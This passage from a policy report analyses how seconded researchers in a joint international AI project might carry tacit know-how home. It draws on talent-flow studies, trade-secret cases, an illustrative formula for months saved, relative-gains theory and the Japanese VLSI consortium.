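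Patents are an imperfect measure of tacit knowledge because they are written documents. A citation shows only that the applicant or a patent examiner knew about an earlier invention. Patents are even less useful for frontier AI, where laboratories rely much more on secrecy.

Wang, Feng and Sun's *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) used 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace AI workers moving among more than 16,000 American companies. It estimated how each company's output depended on its own resources and on the AI investments of the companies it hired from. Companies gained from those investments, and the gain was two to three times as large as for other information technology, after allowing for the number of workers. An earlier study by Tambe and Hitt put the gain from hiring experienced IT staff at 20–30% of what the original firms earned on their own IT investment.

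The size of the gain depended heavily on which companies the hires came from. Hiring from companies that had few layers of management and experimented rapidly raised productivity significantly, while hiring from other companies did little. Wang and colleagues think that people at the first group of companies learn more of the whole job. They become generalists because they see what fails when real customers use a model and have to work with colleagues in other specialities. If this is right, a joint project that kept each secondee to one narrow task would reduce what she could do for her home programme, even if she never had access to any secrets.

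A growing company may hire from good companies because it is already doing well, which would make hiring look more useful than it is. Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this, for example by using differences in how strictly American states enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. A more serious problem is that most of the companies in their data were using AI in ordinary business, such as search at Airbnb and recommendations at Netflix, rather than building frontier models. In those jobs, knowing the customers and the data matters more than in a laboratory that trains general models.

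Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, asked whether it also matters which companies a firm exchanges staff with. They used about 535 million employment records to map moves of AI workers from 2010 to 2022, and scored each company higher if AI workers moved to it from other well-connected companies. When a company's score rose by a typical amount (one standard deviation), its market value, including debt, was about 2.3% higher the following year, after allowing for the size of its AI workforce and its assets. The effect is small, and market value reflects investors' opinion of a company rather than what its engineers can do. The study also left out moves between its three regions, the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, so it doesn't show what happens when people take their skills to another continent.

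Leading positions are less secure in AI than in other work. In an average year, 27% of the most central American companies in the AI network dropped out of the top group, compared with under 10% in the network for other workers. Companies outside the group can therefore reach it, although the data do not show whether they did so by hiring.

None of these studies measured how a frontier laboratory's models improved after it hired someone from a rival. The closest is a map of careers in *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which treats the movement of key people between organisations as a mechanism of knowledge transfer. It traces the intellectual ancestry of nearly every important frontier model through OpenAI, and OpenAI's through Google Brain, Google's former AI research group. But the field was small, so almost any new laboratory would have had to recruit from the few that already existed. The map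 cannot show whether the new laboratories would have been much slower without these recruits.

Employers clearly believe that capability follows people. Wang and colleagues cite reports that Meta offered leading researchers between $200 million and $500 million each in 2025, though an employer might pay that much partly to keep someone away from a competitor, or might simply be overpaying. That October, Meta cut more than 600 jobs in its AI division, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that having good people is not enough. This is weak evidence, because companies cut jobs for many reasons.

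### What people took as files and what they took as experience

Yao Shunyu's move from OpenAI to Tencent resembles the research leader's return described earlier. Nikkei Asia reported in late 2025 that Tencent had made him its chief AI scientist. No public report suggests that he took any documents, so whatever Tencent gained from OpenAI through him came from his experience. He would know which kinds of problem OpenAI thought worth pursuing, and he now has the authority to act on that knowledge. Nobody outside Tencent can say how much time this has saved the company. He thinks Chinese teams struggle most with unproven ideas, so he may be most useful in choosing which of those to pursue.

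Linwei Ding's case was mainly about files. Google hired Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in 2019, and he worked on the systems that link thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training AI. From May 2022 to May 2023 he copied confidential material to a personal account. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors showed the jury evidence of more than 2,000 pages on Google's chips, its networking equipment and the software that coordinates them. He founded a company in China, Zhisuan, while still working for Google, and resigned in December 2023.

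Ding offered investors his experience as well. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document from the indictment that mentioned "experience" with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". An engineer who had worked on such a system could honestly claim that experience without stealing any files. But the files covered chips, networks and software, which is more than one person could remember or would normally have worked on, so they would have helped with the parts of the system that Ding could not reproduce from memory.

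In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, set aside the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the trade-secret convictions, above the standard range of up to six months. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

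In October the American government also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that it accused of providing Zhisuan's first funding. MiraclePlus denies investing. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* says that Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train AI models. There is no public evidence that the platform came close to Google's, so the case shows what someone can copy but very little about what a small company can do with it. In a joint project, the organisation receiving stolen files might belong to another member government, which would be much harder to punish than a start-up.

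A US court declined to treat OpenAI's hiring of staff from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as theft. xAI had sued OpenAI for recruiting its employees and allegedly encouraging them to take confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, writing that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time, but to no misconduct by OpenAI itself (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). xAI changed its complaint and lost again on 15 June, without permission to amend it further, because it had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take trade secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). In Lin's view, asking new staff about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI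 Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

The court did not decide whether anyone had taken files, and xAI has brought a separate case against an engineer. Its suit against OpenAI failed because xAI had nothing to connect OpenAI with a theft. The eight people still knew what they had learned at xAI and could use much of it at OpenAI without copying anything. A home programme that questions its returning secondee about her work would be doing what new employers routinely do. If the joint project's members wanted to prevent that, they would need to prohibit it in their agreement, because ordinary trade-secret law, at least in the United States, would probably not stop it.

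Even a clear rule would be hard to enforce. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that if xAI's suit had gone ahead, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used the stolen secrets. Copied files leave traces, as Ding's uploads did, but a method a researcher remembers leaves almost none, because a finished model does not reveal where its makers got their ideas. Suppose that a year after its secondee came home, a member's national laboratory began training models with a method that the joint project had kept secret. The other members could suspect her, but the laboratory could say that its own staff had thought of the method, and that could well be true, as DeepSeek's work on reasoning models shows.

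## Estimating how far returning staff advance a home programme

Nobody appears to have measured how much time a returning secondee saves a home programme, but the nuclear record and the careers of AI researchers show what the saving depends on. A simple formula can combine those factors. It is an illustration that does not come from any published study, and most of the values used below are guesses.

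months saved = a × u × min(L, s × G)

G is the number of months by which the home programme trails the joint project when its staff return. A share s of that lag comes from missing know-how and the rest from a lack of chips, data or money, so advice can save at most s × G months. L is the diffusion lag, the number of months before the same know-how would reach the programme by other routes. If a method will appear in a journal in four months, bringing it home today saves at most four months. The saving therefore cannot exceed min(L, s × G), the smaller of the two. Finally, a is the share of the know-how that the returning team absorbed, and u is the share of what they absorbed that the programme can use.

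### Three members of one project

Suppose three member states are each 12 months behind the joint project, and its know-how would take 12 months to reach them by other routes.

| | Rival rich in computing power | Middling member | Member short of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the lag due to missing know-how (s) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Share of the know-how absorbed (a) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
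| Share usable at home (u) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Months saved | 6.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

Missing know-how causes half of the middling member's lag, or six months. Its team absorbed half of the know-how it needed, and the programme can use 60% of that, so it saves 0.5 × 0.6 × 6 = 1.8 months. The rival has plenty of chips, so it lags mainly because it lacks know-how, and it can try almost anything its staff suggest. The third member lags mainly because it has too few chips, which returning staff cannot supply.

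The rival saves about 17 times as much as the member short of computing power, although its team learned only 1.4 times as much. The rest of the difference comes from s, which is four times as high, and u, which is three times as high. Both depend largely on computing power. If these guesses are roughly right, a government trying to predict a rival's gains should look at the rival's data centres before the quality of the people it sends.

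Some evidence supports giving the third member low values. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, argues in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably cannot make up the difference by being more efficient. It doubts that copying the leaders' methods helps enough, partly because knowledge also flows the other way. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so whatever they have learned from the leaders has not removed the need for those experiments.

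New methods can also be more useful to a programme with more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. In small training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, the Transformer needed about a sixth of the computing power for the same result. In runs thirty times larger, it needed a twenty-sixth, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A secondee could explain such a method equally well in two countries, and the country with more chips would gain more from it. But the experiments were tiny by the standards of frontier AI, and nobody knows whether the pattern continues in the largest runs.

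The value of u may also be too low. A programme with few chips has the strongest reason to adopt a method that saves them, and may be more willing to risk trying it than a leader, whose failed runs would cost far more. If the secondee had mostly learned how to save computing power, u might be well above 0.3. Even with u at 1, however, the formula gives a saving of only 1.2 months.

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting AI methods from theft, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) agree that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone equipped to use it, but decline to estimate what any particular theft would be worth. They also note that a recipient who cannot use a method might pass it on to someone who can. The formula does not account for this. A member with u of 0.3 could in principle pass a method to a country with u of 0.9.

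### How soon the know-how would arrive anyway

The 12-month diffusion lag in these cases may be too long. Epoch AI has measured a related delay, the time it takes the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, to catch up with the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average gap was four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

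If L is four months, the middling member saves 1.2 months instead of 1.8. The nearest rival's saving falls by far more, and the saving for the member short of computing power doesn't change.

| Diffusion lag (L) | Rival rich in computing power | Middling member | Member short of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 7 months | 4.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 months | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

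The table includes a row for seven months because four may be too low. The gap grew to six months when Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up only if it scored strictly higher than the closed model. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Closed laboratories also sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although some of the services that run open models for testers may make them look worse than they are. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and at about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

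The same kind of comparison is a check on G. According to Just Security, Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. With G at 7 and L back at 12, the rival in the first table would save 3.5 months. A Chinese programme would probably save less, because China is short of advanced chips, which would put its s below 0.8.

All these figures describe finished models, but a method may spread faster than the model that contains it, because a laboratory that learns the method still has to train a model with it. Epoch AI suggests that this typically takes three months, so the makers of an open model that appears four months after its closed counterpart may have known how to make it after only one. Epoch AI also repeats a word-of-mouth account that Anthropic built a reasoning model within about two weeks of the announcement of o1. If L is one month, even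 the rival would save only about 0.6 months.

There are also reasons to expect methods to spread more slowly. Epoch AI counts from a model's release, but a secondee would know the method from the day it worked. Laboratories can also approach a model's performance without learning how its makers achieved it. For example, a small academic team that knew only the general design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, produced a substitute within about seven months. It scored 80% on a standard test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. DeepMind published the full method on the day the team's work came out, so nobody learned how long the team would have taken to work out the rest. Language models are even easier to imitate, because competitors can train on their answers. A joint project could prevent this, and avoid alerting competitors, by not releasing its models.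 Its know-how might then stay inside the project for much longer than four months, except for what its staff took home.

A single value of L is a simplification. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some methods to give their owners an advantage for only weeks, and others for years. The length of the secondment also matters. If every method leaked out after four months, a researcher who came home after two years would find that her colleagues had already read about most of what she learned in the first twenty months. She could still teach them the methods she learned in the last four months, and things that don't usually leak, such as which experiments failed and how to recognise trouble in a large run.

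### Turning a compute multiplier into months

A secondee may be able to say that a method gives the same model for a third of the computing power without having any idea how many months that is worth. Such a method has a compute multiplier of three. To convert it, one needs to know how quickly methods are improving anyway. If they improve g-fold in a year, they improve by g^(t/12) in t months. Setting that equal to the multiplier and solving for t gives

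months = 12 × ln(multiplier) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Estimates of g vary a great deal. An influential study from 2024 put it at about 3 for pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found about 6, using data on newer models. In the same month, December 2025, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) arrived at 16 or 60, depending on how one averages the results. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

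| Yearly growth in efficiency (g) | Estimate | Months that a threefold multiplier is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2024 study, pre-training only | 12 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | About 7 |
| 16× | MIRI, median | About 5 |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | About 3 |

A method saves the home programme less time when g is higher, because an equal improvement would have arrived sooner from elsewhere. Muon, which doubled what Moonshot's model learned from each token, would save almost five months if g were 6× a year and two months if it were 60×.

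Ho and colleagues put 179 models on one scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests, and then separated the effect of computing power from that of better methods and data. They assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F the computing power used to train it, k the benefit of extra computing power, and b the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, the open models made by Meta, because within a family the recipe stays the same and only the size changes. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

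The result depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only 12 models. Two of the Llama families gave growth of 4× and 5× a year, but the third gave 20× for no obvious reason. Given this uncertainty, the rate could be anything from 1× to 50× a year. A threefold multiplier would be worth about three months at 50×. At 1×, methods would not be improving, and the home programme would never get the threefold saving without its secondee.

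MIRI used a more direct method. For each level of capability, it took the models that had reached that level with less computing power than any before them, and measured how quickly the amount fell between 2023 and 2025. This is the rate at which latecomers catch up, and it includes the benefit of copying. Ho and colleagues tried to leave that benefit out by excluding distilled models, which learn from the answers of a stronger model. According to Epoch AI, an early distilled model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the original's ability with 3% of the computing power. MIRI argues that this saving should be counted because laboratories will go on using existing models to train new ones.

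The direct method also exaggerates some gains. xAI's Grok 3 used a lot of computing power and was the first model in MIRI's data to reach one of the levels, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. As MIRI says, nobody had improved the methods tenfold in that week. The line for that level implied a 30,000-fold improvement a year, while the line for the next level up implied only a twofold one. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* attributed the high average to inefficient models such as Grok 3, but when MIRI removed them the weighted average fell only to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Developers may also have trained newer models for the tests, and many of these are reasoning models, which need less computing power for training but more each time somebody uses them. MIRI's best guess after considering all this is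 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 200×.

The catch-up rate is the better guide for a home programme that can read other laboratories' papers and train on their models' answers, and a threefold multiplier probably advances such a programme by three to five months. Ho and colleagues' rate is the better guide for a programme that has to work things out alone, either because it is already near the frontier or because others withhold their models from it. The values of g and L should also be consistent. If catch-up runs at 60× a year, know-how must be spreading quickly, which is inconsistent with a diffusion lag of 12 months.

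Each formula can be used to check the other. At 6× a year, the six months that the rival saves correspond to a compute multiplier of about 2.5, and the middling member's 1.8 months to about 1.3. Methods with multipliers of both sizes exist, so neither case is absurd. When the multiplier is known, it can also replace part of the first formula. Suppose the middling member's team returns with a threefold multiplier, worth about seven months at 6× a year. The share a drops out, because the multiplier already accounts for what the team brought. With L at four months and u at 0.6, the programme saves 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 months.

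However, a secondee may not be able to bring home the whole multiplier. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. At Epoch AI's rough guess of 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, although the two designs are not very different. Epoch AI thinks much of the gain must have come from better training data, which the secondee's home programme would have to prepare again or pay for.

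### The inputs that matter most

Halving a or u halves the result for every member. The formula uses the smaller of L and s × G, so changing one of those three inputs does not always change the result. For the member short of computing power, L makes no difference unless it falls below 2.4 months. For the rival, L is the most important input. The rival saves 0.6 months if know-how spreads in one month and 6.0 months if it takes 12. A leading country that worries about a strong rival should therefore first find out how quickly its methods become known. With a weaker member, it would learn more by asking how many chips that member will have by the time its people go home.

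Researchers have roughly measured G and g, and the open-model gap gives an approximate value for L. Nobody has measured s, a or u. Measuring s would require two programmes with equal computing power but unequal know-how, and governments don't run programmes in such pairs, as the comparison between Britain and the Soviet Union showed. Measuring a would be easier, because a joint project could put the same technical questions to its departing secondees and to the staff who stayed. A home programme could measure u by recording which of a secondee's suggestions it adopted within a year, but it would have little reason to share the result with the other members.

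The formula is also inexact because know-how does not divide neatly into shares. The product a × u is probably too high for a team that comes home with a few scattered specialities, and may be much too low for a research leader who knows the one result that matters. The formula also leaves out what a programme does with its head start. A laboratory that has a better model two months early can use it to speed up its own research, and Epoch AI expects that advantage to grow as models take over more of the work.

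Estimates of L are least reliable for the know-how that staff are best placed to carry home. The open-model gap measures what finished models can do, and no comparable series exists for knowledge of failed experiments or judgement in large training runs. If that know-how stays private for years, as it may, the diffusion lag for part of what a secondee brings home could be far longer than four months, and the saving larger than a calculation based on open models suggests.

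## Why a member might hold back its staff or refuse others'

In the cases worked out above, returning staff saved a rival with plenty of computing power about six months, but saved a member with little computing power less than half a month. A government that expects a difference like that may prefer no exchange of staff. It can keep its own researchers at home, oppose the admission of other countries' researchers, or do both. It may choose only one because the two measures involve different losses.

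### Sending staff and admitting staff

A government that seconds researchers to a joint project loses them during the secondment, and permanently if the laboratory or a nearby company hires them. It also gives away some of what they know. A researcher who has trained large models at home can hardly do good work in the project without drawing on that experience, and her colleagues, including secondees from rival countries, will learn from it. In return, her government gets whatever she learns, provided she comes home.

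Admitting a rival's secondees costs most to the members that know more than the rival does.

| Decision | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a researcher | The joint project, the secondees who work beside her and, if she returns, her home programme | Her home programme, which loses her work for a time and some know-how that only it had |
| Admitting a rival's researcher | The rival's home programme, and the joint project, which gets another pair of hands | Members that were ahead of the rival |

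Each government decides alone whom to send, and it can hold back without saying so. It can offer people it can easily spare, call them home early, or tell them to do as the British laser builders did and answer questions without volunteering anything. Members normally decide together whom to admit, so a small member may be unable to block an admission. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the United States could probably exclude a country's researchers on its own, if staffing counts as an ordinary decision. An ally that objected to someone the United States admitted could do little except keep its own people away.

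Holding back also hurts the government that does it, because its home programme gets the project's documents without the tacit knowledge.

### Grieco's formula

In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco explained, in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, why states might turn down arrangements that would benefit them. He was defending realism, the theory that states have no authority above them and must look after their own security. According to Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, Grieco thought that a state cares less about maximising its own gain than about preventing others from improving their position relative to its own. He put this into a formula:

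U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. U is the arrangement's value to the state after accounting for that gap. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies.

Suppose that refusing an exchange of staff is worth zero, so a state accepts whenever U is positive. If its partner gains more than it does, it accepts when k is less than V ÷ (W − V). For example, take two members with similar programmes, one gaining 3 from the exchange and the other gaining 5. For the first, U is 3 − 2k, so it would refuse only if k were above 1.5, meaning that it minded each unit of the gap more than one and a half times as much as it valued a unit of its own gain.

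Now suppose that one member gains 1 and the other 4. For the member gaining 1, U is 1 − 3k, so it accepts only if k is below one third. This is roughly the position of the member with the most know-how. V is small because it already knows most of what the others could teach it, and W is large because the others can learn a lot from it. For its partner the numbers are reversed, so U is 4 + 3k, which is positive whatever the value of k. On this reasoning, the member that is behind never refuses, so the leader decides whether the exchange happens.

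However, the member that gains least is not always the one that knows most. With months saved as a rough measure of gain, the middling member gained 1.8 and the rival rich in computing power gained 6.0, so the middling member would accept the exchange only if k were below about 0.43. The member short of computing power gained 0.4, so its k would have to be below about 0.07. But a country with very few chips is not usually competing for the lead in AI, so it may hardly care how far ahead the rival gets.

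A member may also be able to send weaker people instead of its best. Suppose that it gains 3 and its partner gains 5 if it sends its best, as before. If it sends weaker people, who learn less and teach less, it gains 1.5 and its partner gains 2. At k = 0.5 the member does better by sending its best people, with a U of 2 against 1.25. The two choices are equal at k = 1, and between k = 1 and k = 3 the member does best by sending weaker people. Above k = 3 it prefers to send nobody. Judging by this example, whose numbers are invented, a worried member would first send weaker people and would refuse altogether only if it became much more worried.

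Lieshout objects that Grieco leaves out what a state can expect if it refuses. A state may dislike that an ally will gain far more from an alliance, and still join because it would otherwise face certain destruction by a common enemy. In the example where the leader gains 1 and its partner 4, refusing might let another country take the lead, which could be worth −2 to the leader. The leader would then accept for any k below 1, rather than only below one third. But a leader that expects to do well alone might value refusal at +2, and it would then decline however little it minded the gap. Much therefore depends on whether the leading country believes it can stay ahead by itself.

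Lieshout also shows that the formula is less strict than Grieco's own description of how states behave. Grieco wrote that a state will decline if its partner is likely to gain relatively more. In Lieshout's example, a state gains 25 and its partner 60, so by Grieco's description the state would decline. But with k at 0.7, U is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and the state accepts. Lieshout counts this against the formula as a statement of realism. The formula may be closer than Grieco's description to how governments behave, since they do sign agreements from which a partner gets more.

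A leader can also ask for compensation. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues that any agreement divides something, so a larger share for one side always means a smaller share for the other. Its example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, in which India accepted less than it wanted, whatever goodwill followed. On this view, a refusal to exchange staff may be an opening position in a negotiation. Suppose the leader would gain 1 and its partner 4. If the partner gives up 1 of its gain, as money or computing time, the leader gains 2 and the partner keeps 3. The leader now accepts for any k below 2, where k is the weight it gives to the gap between the partner's gain and its own. This works only if the two sides can roughly agree on what the staff will learn, and nobody has measured that.

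### How many rivals there are, and what a gap can do

Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, replied to Grieco that relative gains matter much less when there are many states. With only two, anything my partner gains could endanger me. With ten, an exchange with one of them also moves both of us ahead of the other eight, and if I stay out I may fall behind those who take part.

The effect appears if W in Grieco's formula is the average gain of all the other states instead of one partner's gain. In a world of two states, a state that gains 1 while its partner gains 4 accepts only if k is below one third. In a world of ten equal states, where the other eight gain nothing, the average gain of the others is 4 ÷ 9, or about 0.44. That is less than 1, so the state accepts however sensitive it is to gaps. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International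 System*, disputes Snidal's result. He thinks it rests on two inaccurate assumptions and that Snidal is wrong about how states measure a relative gain.

States are unequal in AI, so the average should give more weight to the ones a government worries about. Suppose the United States puts 90% of the weight on China. If China gains 4 from an exchange, the United States gains 1 and nobody else gains anything, W is 3.6, and the United States accepts only if k is below about 0.38. That limit would be nearly the same if there were only two states, so Snidal's reply offers little reassurance about a project that includes both countries.

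It works better for the partnership without the United States that Abecassis and colleagues propose. A French government might put 40% of the weight on the United States, 40% on China and 20% on Canada. If Canada gains 4 from an exchange of staff, France gains 1, and the United States and China gain nothing, W is 0.8, and France accepts at any k. But if Canadian secondees later took jobs at American companies, the United States would gain too, and the exchange would look worse to France.

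Snidal's argument leaves out a disadvantage of large groups. Lieshout points out that states cooperate more easily when their group is small enough for them to notice if one of them isn't doing its part. Everyone in a four-member project would know which government had sent its second-rate researchers, but a member of a thirty-member project could probably get away with it for longer.

Robert Powell asked instead why a state should mind a gap at all. In his model, states first divide the gains from cooperation and can then use what they have gained against each other. If the losses from fighting are so high that neither would start it, an unequal division does no harm and both accept it. If the losses are low enough for a state to turn an advantage into a successful attack, the other state refuses to cooperate, even though it would have gained something. On Powell's account, k depends on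 the weapons and circumstances of the time, so two governments with unchanged outlooks could be relaxed about a gap in one decade and alarmed by it in the next.

Whether an AI gap can become a threat depends partly on what the AI is for. A rival with a six-month lead in finding software weaknesses might be able to use it at once, and a cyberattack costs far less than a war, whereas the same lead in predicting protein shapes can't do much harm. Nuclear weapons make full-scale war between the largest powers extremely destructive, so on Powell's reasoning an AI lead should worry them less. They would have more reason to worry if the lead helped one side disable the other's nuclear forces, or if better models sped up research so much that a small lead kept growing.

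A joint project could therefore try to admit rivals' staff only to work that nobody could use as a weapon. Petropoulos and colleagues propose something like this, reserving sensitive work for in-house teams. This is difficult with general-purpose models, because a researcher who learns to train a model that is good at science learns most of what she needs to train one that is good at hacking.

### Races to learn

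Business researchers met the same problem when competing companies began to form alliances. In *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances*, Hamel (1991) analysed nine international alliances in detail and concluded that some partners are much better at learning than others, and that unequal learning shifts bargaining power between them. If one company contributes a manufacturing method and the other a sales network, the second can ask for better terms once it has learned the method, because it then needs its partner less than its partner needs it. Hamel also thought that how long an alliance lasts is a poor measure of its success, because an alliance may end early when one partner has learned all it wanted.

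*The Scope of Alliances* distinguishes between common benefits, which all the partners share, and private benefits, which only some of them get. In a joint AI project, a finished model that every member may use would be a common benefit, while a training method that a secondee takes home and applies in her national laboratory would be a private one. Khanna, Gulati and Nohria argue in *The dynamics of learning alliances* (1998) that rivalry in an alliance is worst when a firm's private benefits are large compared with the common ones. A partner that is there mainly for private benefits has little reason to keep contributing once it has them, so each partner has an interest in learning faster than the other and revealing less.

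Khanna and colleagues predict which partners will behave this way using what they call relative scope, which compares the field an alliance covers with all the fields in which a partner is active. A company with many businesses outside the alliance has more places to apply what it learns than one whose whole business lies inside it. In a joint AI project, a member with a large home programme has the most private uses for what its staff learn, and so the strongest reason to race. Members would have much less reason to race if the project replaced national projects altogether, as Belfield suggests it might.

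Managers can also influence how people behave. Inkpen's *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances* (2000) criticised Khanna and colleagues for using simple economic models that are somewhat disconnected from how people manage alliances. *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* likewise attributes much of an alliance's success or failure to how the partners manage their learning together.

If these theories apply to borrowed staff, we would expect competing firms to resist sharing a laboratory, send people they can spare, and keep their valuable work elsewhere. Four research consortia give some idea of whether firms behave this way.

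### The VLSI laboratory in Japan

From 1976 to 1980, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, which competed in computers and chips, ran a joint laboratory on very large scale integrated (VLSI) circuits, chips with many more components than earlier ones. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983) reconstructs the project from its internal records and from interviews with the main participants, who had reason to remember it favorably.

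The companies did resist the idea, which was not theirs. Sakakibara traces it to politicians of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, while the National Academies' *"Hybrid" Organizations* credits officials of the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) and leaders of its Electrotechnical Laboratory. The companies went along because they wanted the subsidies. They spent half a year arguing about where to put the laboratory and about a year choosing its research topics. The managing director, Masato Nebashi, said they made no attempt to hide their hostility during those discussions.

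The laboratory had about 100 researchers, averaging somewhat under 20 from each company, plus a few from MITI's laboratory. Most stayed for all four years. They were nearly all under 40 but already had experience in industry. The laboratory's manager, Yasuo Tarui, who was also on loan from MITI's laboratory, chose them by drawing up a list based on academic performance and asking the companies to lend him the people on it. He already knew about 20 of them, who formed the core of the staff.

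This procedure should have made it harder for the companies to keep their best people back. But the National Academies chapter reports that close observers thought the project had difficulty attracting the highest-quality researchers because its aim of catching up with the American company IBM was too near-term to interest them. Tarui may have got most of the names he asked for without getting the best engineers, since academic performance is an imperfect guide to engineering ability. If the observers were right, good researchers may have stayed away by choice, without their companies holding them back.

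The companies kept the work closest to their products, including design techniques, out of the joint laboratory. It worked only on what they called common and basic technology, such as drawing extremely fine lines on silicon and growing better silicon crystals. Tarui regarded this choice as one reason for the project's success, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*. Applied work went to two other laboratories, one for Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and one for NEC and Toshiba. Their staff were scattered among the companies and exchanged little information. The companies did most of the project's research in their own laboratories.

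Even inside the joint laboratory the companies did not mix completely. Five companies each supplied the leader of one team, and MITI's laboratory supplied the leader of the sixth. No team was supposed to consist of people from one company, but most of the Toshiba leader's team came from Toshiba. Three of the six teams, led by people from Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba, worked on the same problem of drawing fine lines. Sakakibara takes this as a sign of how important the problem was. The overlap may also have allowed three competitors to pursue it without depending on each other.

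The researchers were cold towards each other at first, and Nebashi worked hard to change that. The research rooms were open to everyone on Saturdays, about 40 people attended the regular internal meetings, and Nebashi drank with the staff as often as he could. One participant called his method "management by whisky". He also left each company to assess its own people, because he feared that researchers who felt cut off from their employers would be less willing to cooperate.

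The patent applications give a rough measure of how far this worked. Single inventors accounted for 58% of them, colleagues from one company for 25%, and people from different companies for 16%. About two in five applications with more than one inventor therefore involved people from competing companies. That is a lot for former rivals, although five in six of all applications still involved no cooperation between companies.

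When the project ended, all the researchers went back to their companies. Nebashi, who was not on loan from any company, took a job with IBM's Japanese subsidiary. The researchers had learned about a technology that their employers were about to use. Tarui said Japan had caught up with IBM in chip technology through the project, and the share of chip-making equipment that Japan imported fell from 70–80% to about 50%. According to the Computer History Museum's *1978*, a follow-on phase with five companies gave Japan the lead in memory chips. This doesn't show what the returning researchers contributed, because the companies also received written results, equipment and money. The project spent two to three times what the five companies could otherwise have spent each year on chip research.

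Three circumstances made the theories' predictions less likely to come true here than in a joint AI project. The five companies were close competitors at a similar level, so none had the leader's reason to refuse. All of them feared IBM, which was outside the project, and by Snidal's argument a gap between two of them probably mattered less than the gap between all of them and IBM. Their government paid a large part of the cost, 43% by Sakakibara's figures, and could insist on a joint laboratory in return. Governments that set up a joint AI project would have no higher authority that could require one.

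The project's end fits the theory of learning races better than its beginning does. According to a speaker at a later National Academies symposium, there was virtually no collaboration in the Japanese chip industry during the 1980s. The companies had learned what they came for and went back to competing. The speaker's claim can't be wholly true, since nine companies worked together from 1981 to 1986 on chips that combine light and electronics. But *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (Fujimura, 2009) describes how policymakers launched a series of projects modeled on VLSI only after the industry slumped in the 1990s.

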